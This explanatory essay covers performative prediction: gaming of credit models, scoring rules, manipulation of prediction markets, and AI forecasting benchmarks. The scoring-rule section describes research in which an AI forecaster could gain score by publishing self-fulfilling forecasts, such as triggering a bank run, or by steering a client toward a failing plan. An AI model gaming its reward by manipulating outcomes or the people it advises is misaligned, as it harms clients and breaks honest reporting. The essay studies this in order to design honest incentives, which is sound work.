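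When the bank retrains, it finds that only one of the 11 people at 60 repaid, so it raises the cut-off to 61. The applicants adjust again, and the cycle repeats until the cut-off reaches 65, where five of the 11 people at the cut-off default and six repay. Rejecting all 11 would now cause more mistakes than accepting them, so the bank stops there, with five bad loans. This rule is stable but not optimal, because the bank would make no mistakes with a cut-off of 70, which everyone who starts between 60 and 69 can still reach and nobody who starts below 60 can.

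Under the perfect rule, ten people who would have repaid anyway now have to game the system to get a loan. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that rules that are optimal under this standard model of gaming impose the largest burden on people within a broad class of alternative models. The standard model also assumes that everyone games the system in the same rational way. If some fixed share of people don't, there may be no stable rule.

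Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation that used the credit records of 18,357 people, about 45% of whom had defaulted. Borrowers could alter three of ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many property loans they had. When these features were hard to change, borrowers changed them little and retraining converged within a few rounds. When they were easy to change, the model kept swinging back and forth. The records were real, but the borrowers' reactions came from a formula. The experiment therefore shows how retraining behaves if borrowers follow that formula, but it doesn't test whether real borrowers follow it.

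### When someone invents a new move

Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same distribution of cases, D(θ), whatever year it is used. People rarely respond to forecasts that consistently. If the library's supporters fill the gallery after a 90% forecast and the closure plan turns out to have had little backing, they may ignore the next 90% forecast.

The researchers also assume that similar models produce similar cases. This is most plausible for large crowds, because thousands of voters or borrowers have slightly different thresholds for acting, so their sudden individual changes in behavior average out. It is much less plausible when the outcome depends on one company director or one general. Legal disputes can also change suddenly, because sharing a forecast of the ruling can lead the parties to settle, and then no ruling is made.

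A newly invented countermove breaks both assumptions. Suppose the first newspaper has estimated f(p) = 0.9 − 0.6p from years of council votes and correctly publishes 56%. Then a supporter discovers that the building qualifies for protection as a historic monument. Applying is a lot of work, so they will do it only if the forecast is at least 50%, but if they do, the chance of closure drops to 10%. The chance of closure is the same as before for forecasts below 50%, but at 50% it now falls from 60% to 10%. This removes the old fixed point, and no forecast now matches the chance of closure that results from publishing it.

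The newspaper's records contained no warning because they covered only the moves that supporters already knew. The recorded reaction was moderate, well within the condition for convergence. Records of takeovers before the poison pill was invented likewise covered only the moves known at the time.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, observes that performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly people react instead of modelling what they want. This is convenient because a bank can measure how borrowers reacted without knowing their motives. But a forecaster trying to anticipate new countermoves needs to know people's motives, because they determine who will look for countermoves and how hard they will try.

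A forecaster can allow for surprises when calculating the fixed point. Suppose the editor thinks there is a 10% chance that the supporters have found a move like the monument application, which they would use if the forecast were 50% or more. In that range the chance of closure becomes 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.6p) + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82 − 0.54p, and the correct forecast falls from 56% to 53%. It will be right on average over many such votes. If she puts the chance of such a move above 20%, the chance of closure drops so much at a forecast of 50% that no forecast is correct. She would then do better to publish her reasoning without a number, or both figures with the condition attached to each.

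### Estimating the reaction from data

The newspaper needs to know the slope of the reaction to its forecast, which is 0.6 in the first formula. A forecaster with many similar cases can estimate this slope by recording the forecast, the facts and the result for each case, then using the forecast as an additional input when predicting the result. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) sets out when this works for forecasts that change outcomes but not the features of a case.

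The correction fails when the same facts always lead to the same forecast and the forecast varies smoothly with the facts. If libraries with few visitors always get a high forecast of closure, a forecaster can't use the data to separate the effect of having few visitors from the effect of the forecast. Rounding the forecasts can make it possible to separate them. If a website rounds to the nearest ten, a library at 64% appears as 60% and one at 66% appears as 70%, though the two are almost identical. It can also be possible if the forecast varies with the facts in a more complicated way than the real relationship between facts and results.

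The cleanest way to measure a forecast's effect on the outcome is to randomize the published forecast. Suppose a national website covers 400 libraries and would give each about a 70% chance of closing. It randomly picks half of them and publishes a forecast of 60% for those and 80% for the rest. Of the 200 libraries given 60%, 108 close (54%), and of the 200 given 80%, 84 close (42%). Raising the forecast by 20 points lowered the closure rate by 12 points, so the estimated slope is −0.6.

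Chance could have moved the 12-point difference by about ten points either way, so the slope could be anywhere from about −0.1 to −1.1. That range is too wide to tell whether repeated updating would converge. With 4,000 libraries it would narrow to between about −0.45 and −0.75, which would be enough to tell. The correct forecast, which is the fixed point, is much less sensitive to the slope. If the result at a forecast of 70% is about 48%, halfway between the two groups, the fixed point lies between 50% and 59% across the wider range of slopes. A rough estimate of the reaction therefore gives a forecaster most of the benefit of the correction.

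The drawback of the experiment is that the website's operators deliberately publish figures they don't believe. Smaller changes to the figures would mislead people less, but detecting their effect would take far more cases. Researchers can use the same logic to test whether a warning system does any good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an evaluation of the forecasts that Wisconsin schools use to identify pupils at risk of dropping out. If the warnings work, a forecast of high risk should make a pupil less likely to drop out than would be expected from her circumstances alone.

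Much of the work since 2025 has tried to get more from limited data. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) derived confidence intervals and hypothesis tests for models whose use changes the data, so a forecaster can report the uncertainty in a corrected model. They also showed how to make estimates more precise by combining a small set of known results with a much larger set of machine predictions. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) considers a designer who has only data from before the model's release but knows the form of people's reaction to it. In the cases the paper covers, the designer can use the old data to calculate how a model would perform after people react, and choose one accordingly, without first publishing a series of wrong forecasts.

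A forecaster may know only roughly how people's reactions depend on the forecast. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Lin and Zrnic found that an imperfect formula for the reaction can still beat methods that make no assumptions about its form, as long as the formula isn't too wrong and data are scarce. More data won't remove the error from choosing the wrong formula, but methods without a formula learn so slowly that they may need an unrealistic number of trials to catch up.

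Outcomes can also shift for reasons other than reactions to the forecast. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes shifts that a model causes from those that would have happened anyway. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, allow for both at once. The stable model then changes over time, and they work out when retraining can keep up with it. Suppose opposition to closing libraries grows, and the 0.9 in the first newspaper's formula falls by five points between each forecast and the next. An editor who keeps updating will soon be publishing figures about three points too high every time. If she attributed the whole error to her readers' reaction, she would correct for the wrong cause.

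The people in the data may also react to forecasts differently from everyone else. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, give the example of an app that learns from its existing users and then makes forecasts for new ones. In the worst case, the existing users behave as the app predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the app's record looks excellent even though its forecasts for new users will be wrong. Rodemann and colleagues proved limits on how large this error can be and illustrated them with data on assigning people to job training. They found that retraining on data the forecasts have already distorted can tighten these limits, but that there is a basic trade-off between changing the world with forecasts and learning about it from the results.

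## When accuracy is the wrong goal, or the forecaster has a stake

So far the forecaster has wanted a figure that stays correct after people read it. No such figure exists for the third town, because a published forecast of 50% or more brings in a buyer who cuts the library's chance of closure from 90% to 10%. The forecaster can still be right on average across many such towns, but half of those towns will lose their libraries. She could save most of those libraries by always publishing a figure of 50% or more, even though she knows it is wrong.

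### Being right on average

Suppose 100 towns have such a buyer, and a national website publishes a 49% chance of closure for a random half of them and 51% for the rest. In the 50 towns given 49%, nobody buys the building, and 45 libraries close. In the 50 given 51%, the buyer buys it, and five close. The average forecast is 50%, and 50 of the 100 libraries close.

Perdomo proved that forecasters can always achieve this kind of accuracy, however people react, and that it takes little more data or computing than forecasting something the forecast can't affect. His definition of accuracy is stricter than matching the overall average. Let p be the forecast, y the result (1 or 0) and x the known facts of the case. A test c(x, p) gives each case a weight between −1 and 1, and the forecasts pass if the weighted average error is close to zero:

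average of c(x, p) × (y − p) ≈ 0

A test that gives every case a weight of 1 checks only the overall average, the kind of accuracy Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon considered in 1954. A test that gives rural libraries a weight of 1 and all others 0 checks the rural ones separately. Forecasts that pass every test in a collection are "performatively multicalibrated" with respect to that collection.

Tests can also depend on the forecast, but the method Perdomo describes covers only tests whose weights change smoothly with it. Such a test gives forecasts of 49% and 51% nearly the same weight. Each of the website's forecasts is 41 points away from the real chance in its town, but the errors run in opposite directions, so they almost cancel out and the forecasts are right on average. Sorting the two forecasts into separate groups would reveal the errors, because 90% of the libraries in one group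 had closed and 10% in the other.

The method starts with practice forecasts, which the forecaster has to publish so that people react to them. For each new case, she goes through every possible figure from 0 to 100% and adds up her past errors for each one, giving the most weight to similar cases with forecasts close to that figure. A positive total means the event happened more often than she had forecast. She publishes the figure at which the total is zero. If the total is still positive at 100%, she publishes 100%, and if it is already negative at 0%, she publishes 0%.

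The figure she picks ensures that the next error can't reinforce her accumulated error, whichever way the case turns out, so the square of the accumulated error grows by at most a fixed amount each time. After n cases, the accumulated error is at most about √n, so the average error is at most about 1/√n. This holds even if an opponent sees every forecast before deciding the result. The warehouse attacker couldn't spoil this kind of accuracy by defying each forecast, but he could keep the forecasts near 50%, where they don't help the defender place her guard.

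After the practice run, the forecaster keeps all the rules she used during it and picks one at random for each new case. If people's reactions change smoothly with the forecast, a single forecast could have been enough. If their reactions jump at some threshold, she needs the randomness, because some of her rules give forecasts just below the threshold and others just above it, and only the mixture is right on average.

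This last step depends on people continuing to react as they did during practice, so a newly invented countermove can undo it. Perdomo also assumes that forecasts change results but not the facts of a case, which excludes an applicant who rewrites her CV. The guarantee also needs a lot of practice, and there aren't 10,000 similar takeovers to forecast. With ten tests and 10,000 published forecasts, his formula limits the average error to about 12 percentage points with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to just over one point takes a million forecasts. Actual errors will usually be smaller than these worst-case limits.

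### Valid forecasts that do harm

Perdomo himself calls many of these forecasts undesirable, mainly because they can be useless as predictions. In his example, people almost always go along with the forecast. The event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50% or lower, and one point below it otherwise. Switching at random between 50% and a figure just above it passes every smooth test. But its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. That is about the worst score available, where lower is better. A forecast of zero would make the event 1% likely and score 0.01, and a forecast of 100% would score the same.

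The Brier score doesn't help a forecaster choose between 0% and 100% here, even though her choice almost entirely determines whether the event happens. If the event is a bank run, that choice is all that matters. She has to decide which outcome she wants, or let somebody else decide.

The library website faces a similar choice:

| What the website publishes in the 100 towns | Average forecast | Libraries that close | Brier score |
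|---|---|---|---|
| 49% or 51%, at random | 50% | 50 | 0.26 |
| 50% everywhere | 50% | 10 | 0.25 |
| 90% everywhere | 90% | 10 | 0.73 |
| 10% everywhere | 10% | 90 | 0.73 |

Only the first row's forecasts are accurate in the sense of matching the number of closures. The second row's forecasts are 40 points too high, but they save 40 more libraries and have a slightly better Brier score. The third row's forecasts save as many libraries as the second's, but their score is terrible. A website owner who wanted to keep libraries open would always warn of closure, and the site's record would look bad because the warnings had prevented closures.

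Always publishing a warning has drawbacks that the table leaves out. The buyers will eventually notice that the website never publishes anything below 50%, and may stop believing it. Also, not everyone wants to keep every library, since a council may need the money for a clinic. An editor who exaggerates makes the choice between them for the readers without telling them.

An honest alternative is a conditional forecast, such as a 90% chance of closure if nobody buys the building and a 10% chance if somebody does. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work through a similar case from the Covid-19 pandemic. If a government imposes social distancing whenever forecasters expect many infections, and distancing prevents them, no single forecast of infections can be right. Forecasters can still be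 right if they give two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Boeken et al. proved that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the conditions cover every way the forecast could affect the result. For example, a condition about the buyer isn't enough if a gloomy forecast also makes the librarians look for other jobs.

Accurate forecasts can also do harm when the reaction to them is continuous and nobody exaggerates. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 10% chance of recovery, so surgeons stop operating on them. 10% then recover, so the model is well calibrated, but 40% would have recovered with surgery. The hospital can't discover the mistake from its new records, because nobody in the group has the operation any more.

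### Paying for accuracy

A client who can't check a forecaster's reasoning can pay her according to her Brier score. Her expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is her forecast and q is the event's true probability. If her forecast influences the event, she can improve that score by pushing q towards zero or one, which shrinks the second term.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked whether a different scoring rule would solve this. They had in mind AI systems that only answer questions, which some researchers consider safer than systems that act, but the mathematics applies equally to people. They studied all "strictly proper" rules, which give the best expected score only to honest forecasts when forecasts don't influence the outcome. For every such rule, there is some possible reaction to forecasts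 that makes exactly one forecast correct but lets a different one score better. If the reaction is smooth and otherwise fairly arbitrary, the best-scoring forecast between zero and 100% is almost never correct.

Their example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely, so the chance of a run depends on the forecast p:

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

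Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. The table applies the Brier score to these and to two others.

| Published chance of a run | Resulting chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

Forecasting that a run is certain earns the best score, although that forecast makes a run 95% likely and so is wrong by five points. A forecaster who cared only about her score would publish it and probably ruin the bank, even though she could have honestly forecast 10%.

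Under the Brier score, if the best-scoring forecast is between zero and 100%, it differs from the resulting probability by its distance from 50% times the slope of the reaction at that point, meaning how much the event's probability moves per extra point of forecast. If the slope is one half, the error can reach 25 points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes with about 950 random reactions, and errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. Because the reactions were randomly generated, the simulation doesn't show how large the errors would be in a real market or court.

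### Better ways to pay

For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to correct as one likes, if there is a limit to how strongly people react to the forecast. They do this by making the stakes rise exponentially with the forecast. An expert might then earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and only a few cents near 50%, which no client would agree to. An AI system trained this way might become much worse at forecasting probabilities near 50%. With three or more outcomes, such as a win, a loss and a settlement, no scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had also shown that ordinary rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

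Another remedy is for the forecaster to keep updating her forecast to match people's latest reaction, as in the previous section, until it is stable and therefore correct. In the bank example, a newspaper that starts below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%. The forecaster no longer gains by causing a run, but a starting guess above 60% can still cause one.

Boeken and colleagues proposed scoring only the first term, (p − q)², so that a forecaster gains nothing by making the event more predictable. Nobody observes q directly, but a client can estimate this term from pairs of similar cases. If two similar libraries both get a forecast of 60%, and one closes while the other stays open, the estimate is (0.6 − 1) × (0.6 − 0) = −0.24. A single estimate can be far off, even negative, but the average over many independent pairs approaches the true value. The method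 therefore suits a website with hundreds of libraries but is no use for a single court ruling.

Asking for conditional forecasts can also tempt a forecaster to lie in order to influence the decision. Suppose a company asks an adviser about two plans and will choose the one with the better forecast. Plan A has a 60% chance of success and plan B has 5%. If she reports those chances, the company picks A and her expected Brier score is 0.24, where lower is better. If she says 4% for A and 5% for B, the company picks B and her expected score is about 0.05. She improves her score by steering the company to a plan that will almost certainly fail, and her false forecast for A is never tested because nobody tries that plan.

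*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) solves this by having the company hire two advisers and pay each their own score minus the other's. If the company picks plan B and both said 5%, both earn zero, so neither gains from steering the company towards an easy question. In a simple simulated environment, training forecasters on this objective improved both their forecasts and the resulting decisions, and could remove manipulative behaviour they had already learned. The method fails if the advisers share their earnings, because their combined pay is always zero and neither would have a reason to be accurate.

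The client can also pay the adviser partly by results. Boeken and colleagues show that a share in the client's success, combined with an accuracy bonus of the right size, rewards both honest forecasts and good decisions. Paying partly by results also helps when forecasters can affect the outcome after they forecast, a problem that Oesterheld and colleagues trace to earlier work by Shi, Conitzer and Guo. Suppose a firm asks an engineer for the probability that a product will ship on time, and fines her $1,000 times the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the product is on time and 0 if it is late. If she says 10%, she will be fined $10 if the product is late and $810 if it is on time. She is therefore $800 better off if it is late, and she may be able to delay it. A $1,000 bonus for shipping on time removes that incentive whatever she forecast. It doesn't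 change which forecast is best for her, because the bonus is the same for any forecast. But the firm has to offer it to everyone who both forecasts and could cause a delay, so with 50 such engineers it would cost $50,000 if the product ships on time.

### Traders who can cause the event

Prediction markets also pay people for being right. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a forecast of about 30%. A trader who can cause the event can profit by buying contracts first and then making it happen.

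Some contracts pay out if a named person says a particular word in public. On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call about the company's results by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". According to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), those words were part of an $84,000 betting market on the sites Kalshi and Polymarket. DL News reported that Armstrong told listeners he had been tracking the market. A forecaster could have counted how often he used each word on earlier calls, but Armstrong could make that count useless in a few seconds by reading out the words.

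The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates prediction markets in the US, claimed that former congressman George Santos manipulated a market on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address. He had to pay $35,000 to settle the claims, according to Law360's *CFTC Fines George Santos Over Prediction Market Trades*. Dawson (2026), in *CFTC issues fine and trading ban to former Congressman George Santos*, reports that the trades were on Kalshi and that he also received a three-year trading ban. In September 2026 the CFTC warned that all contracts on what a person will say, whom they will meet or what they will attend carry a heightened risk of manipulation. Platforms have to deal with that risk before they list such a contract, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

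Bettors may be able to change the outcome of even a weather market. In April 2026 a sensor at Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris recorded an unusual jump in temperature. Polymarket had given one such reading less than a 1% chance, and someone won about $34,000, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*. The French weather service filed a police complaint alleging tampering, citing physical findings on the instrument as well as the data, but this doesn't prove that anyone heated the sensor. Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that betting on these contracts was more than double the usual volume. A meteorologist could have forecast the temperature in Paris perfectly and still lost money, because the contracts depended on the reading from one instrument.

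*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) provides the strongest evidence of manipulation, from Polymarket's contracts on the price of bitcoin. From February 2026, traders could bet on whether bitcoin would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Someone who had bet on a rise could buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to push the price above its starting level. After the launch, net orders on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the final ten seconds of each window. The jump was almost four times as large when the bet was close to even. Part of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by news would have lasted longer.

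Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of windows with the most unusual burst of orders at the end. A side with at least a 90% chance just before the close lost 1% of the time in ordinary windows, but 34% of the time when one of these bursts went against it. Traders protecting themselves against losses on the contract could also place late orders, but they would normally place them gradually and would have little left to protect once the contract was nearly decided.

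Dai and colleagues used public trading records to identify 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators, and calculated that these accounts made $8.2 million in two months. This figure is less certain than the rest because they identified the accounts by their profits in the suspicious windows, so some may belong to people who were lucky.

In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and soon set the averaging period to the last 60 seconds. Pushing the price during the last ten seconds then had only a sixth of its former effect, and the bursts of orders largely disappeared. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in the suspicious windows in the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. We would expect some of that fall, since traders picked for their past profits usually do worse later, but that doesn't explain why the bursts largely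 disappeared.

### When other traders can correct the price

Defenders of prediction markets reply that most traders can't affect most events, and that other traders correct attempts to distort a price. Suppose a rich supporter buys so many contracts on his candidate that the price rises from 40 to 60 cents, while the candidate's real chance is still 40%. Anyone who sells at 60 cents can expect to gain 20 cents on each contract, and the selling brings the price back down. Dai and colleagues review the evidence. In laboratory markets, other traders expected biased orders and allowed for them. In real markets, the effects of documented manipulation attempts soon faded. In one model, a manipulator makes prices more accurate, because the chance to profit from his mistakes leads others to become better informed.

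Correction can be slow or incomplete, though. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) models traders who learn partly from the price and may take a distorted price as news, so the distortion can last. The model implies that markets with more traders are harder to manipulate. Very large bets can also outweigh all the others for a while. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes how a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump in 2024 and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds on Polymarket. Some markets limit each trader's stake, as PredictIt did with a cap of $3,500 in 2025. This restrains manipulators, but also the people who would trade against them.

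All of this concerns traders who distort the price without affecting the event. A trader who causes the event hasn't made the price wrong, so other traders have no error to correct. If they learn what he is planning, they will buy too, which raises the price and cuts his profit but also makes the forecast more accurate. They protect themselves better by refusing to sell to him.

Most traders can't move most events. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a market's price will be close to a correct forecast if every trader has only a small weight in it. Traders bet more than $10 million on the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, and hardly any could have influenced the nine justices. The exceptions are events that one person controls, such as Armstrong's choice of words, and events where a small action can change the result, such as a reading from a single sensor or a price sampled at one instant.

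Comparing the possible profit with the cost of causing an event gives a rough idea of the danger that a trader will cause it. Someone who buys N contracts at c dollars each, then causes the event so that each contract pays $1, gains N × (1 − c). At one cent, contracts that pay out $34,000 cost only $340. To make about the same profit at 90 cents, a trader would have to risk around $300,000. The events priced as least likely are therefore the most profitable to cause per dollar risked, as long as enough people are willing to sell at that price. A 1% forecast deserves trust when causing the event would cost millions, but much less when one person could do it with a household appliance.

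Market designers can raise the cost of manipulation by averaging the price that settles a contract, as Polymarket did, or by giving people more time to trade. Dai and colleagues found a late jump in orders of only about 7% for the fifteen-minute version of the bitcoin contract. Designers can also refuse to list some questions. The Policy Analysis Market, which the Pentagon planned in 2003 for forecasting events in the Middle East, caused outrage because people thought it would let terrorists profit from their own attacks. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* notes that the market would not have allowed bets on where or when attacks would happen.

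Comparing profit with cost won't identify everyone who might cause an event, because some people have motives other than money. The whole market on Armstrong's words was worth $84,000, and he was running a company worth about $90 billion.

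## Testing an AI forecaster on outcomes that people can change

By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on general questions about the future. Some of those questions were about outcomes that people could deliberately change, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by a certain date. But the organisers of the main tests don't report the AI systems' accuracy on those questions separately, so the results are only a partial guide to how well the systems forecast when people might make countermoves.

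### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Every question has a yes-or-no answer. A program generates half the questions from databases on topics such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half, which the institute calls market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

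In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system came from Cassi AI. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind the figure was about 15%, so the superforecasters may well have been slightly better than those two systems.

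The institute last collected superforecasts in July 2024, and it concedes that the statistical adjustment linking them to newer AI forecasts becomes less reliable every year. On market questions, the adjustment subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that the superforecasters scored 0.083 on the 57 market questions that have since resolved, while the market scored 0.100. The comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters therefore depends on how far each beat the market, on different questions and in different years. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, the adjustment is unfair to the AI because the market is now harder to beat.

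Forecasters on ForecastBench also see a recent market price before they answer. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. After allowing for the number of tests, none did significantly better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. When the institute's own baseline models didn't see the price, they scored little better than someone who always answers 50%. A high score on market questions can therefore depend heavily on the price that traders set.

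Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone, rather than in teams as they normally do, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasts, but readers can easily check its complaint about the questions against the institute's examples of market questions, which include whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

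### Metaculus's professionals and its Cup

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a separate test, FutureEval, with questions that its staff write by hand. It compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots, which are programs that forecast without human help. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, to avoid selecting bots that were just lucky in the comparison. It also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

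The points depend on the logarithm of the probability that each team gave to the actual result. If the professionals gave that result 70% on a yes-or-no question, a bot team 20 points behind would have given it about 57%, and a team 0.26 points behind would have given it 69.8%.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
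| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer result, which had a p-value of 0.935. This means that if the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would occur about 94% of the time. That p-value implies the range in the last row. The bots could really have been anywhere from six points behind to six points ahead, so the summer comparison is weaker evidence of equality than the tiny gap suggests.

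Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Averaging forecasts from more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals.

Metaculus also holds a seasonal Cup that anyone can enter. An AI won it for the first time in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup in late August. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company that came third in the spring, but he compares such results to exhibition matches. The Cup's questions range from election results in Ethiopia to the Pope's travel plans, which the Pope can change.

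Wilson, who runs these comparisons at Metaculus, urged caution about an earlier Cup because it had only 60 questions and most of the entrants were amateurs, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). Many entrants also skip most of the questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But only 54 of those people had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also came 33rd among them, as *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026) points out.

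### Whether the skill carries over

Nobody appears to have published results that separate outcomes a few people control from other outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute divides its results into database questions and market questions, and Metaculus divides its own by format. In spring 2026, the bot team was 2.5 points behind on yes-or-no questions and 3.5 points ahead on questions that ask for a number. This is weak evidence that bots are better at forecasting quantities, such as Tesla's deliveries, than decisions, such as OpenAI's listing, because there were only 63 yes-or-no questions and 21 numerical ones. Metaculus itself warns against giving the difference much credence. A question's format also doesn't reliably show whether a few people control the outcome, since a chief executive can delay either deliveries or a listing.

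The closest evidence comes from small groups whose members don't mind outsiders predicting what they will decide, such as Supreme Court justices and the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on past rate decisions in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanations show that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% probability, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The cut came, so the superforecasters were closer, but the difference in squared error is less than 0.01, and it would take many such meetings to show an advantage. Fed officials also tend to signal their decisions in advance, so these forecasts mainly test how well a forecaster reads those signals.

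Metaculus instructs its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This helps on most questions, but it could make forecasts worse when someone is about to act. For example, a government secretly preparing to break a ceasefire may deliberately keep everything normal until the last moment.

Human forecasts about AI suggest that skill in one area doesn't guarantee skill in another. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that well-known forecasters predicted the technology well but politics and culture poorly. For example, the technical forecasts in the scenario *AI 2027* are roughly on track, but it also predicted that the Chinese government would centralise the country's AI labs by mid-2026, which hasn't happened. Nardo's examples are informal, and AI systems may not have the same weaknesses as people. Anticipating countermoves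 also requires conditional forecasts, and AI systems are still worse at these than the best human forecasters.

Profits from betting are harder to dismiss, because the trader on the other side wants the AI to be wrong. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. People whose programs lost everything have less reason to tell anyone. Even if the profit was real, it would mostly show that the AI is better than other traders at judging events that none of them can influence.

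### A tournament on live fundraising campaigns

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested AI on outcomes that people with a stake in them could change. They used 30 technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in the autumn of 2025. The founders could still influence how much they raised, for instance by advertising or asking their friends to pledge.

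The researchers gave each forecaster a summary of about 500 words for each project, without its name or the amount raised so far. They asked 19 language models to compare every pair of the 30 projects, in both orders, and say which would raise more. Each model made 870 comparisons, which produced a ranking of all the projects. The researchers split the same comparisons among 346 managers. Three investors with business-school training each ranked the projects on paper, on camera and without a computer. The researchers put all the forecasts in a public archive before the campaigns ended, so no forecast could have drawn on the final results.

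| Forecaster | Correlation with the final ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| The best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| The managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| The worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |
| Guessing | 0 | 50% |

Gemini's lead over the best investor is large, but with 30 projects it falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). Choosing the best of 19 models after seeing the results also overstates the AI's skill. However, most of the GPT-5 models scored close to 0.7, so Gemini's result wasn't just luck. The managers' low scores are less informative because they made only about 1,040 judgments for 870 comparisons, so most comparisons were judged by only one person. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

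The result is encouraging for forecasting strategic outcomes, but limited. Founders could influence their totals, but they were all trying to raise more money, and none had a reason to make a forecast fail. The money came from thousands of backers, whose individual whims average out. The researchers also didn't show founders the forecasts. A founder who had seen that she was ranked 28th might have tried something new.

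### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove, and that good human forecasters are already close to the best achievable accuracy.

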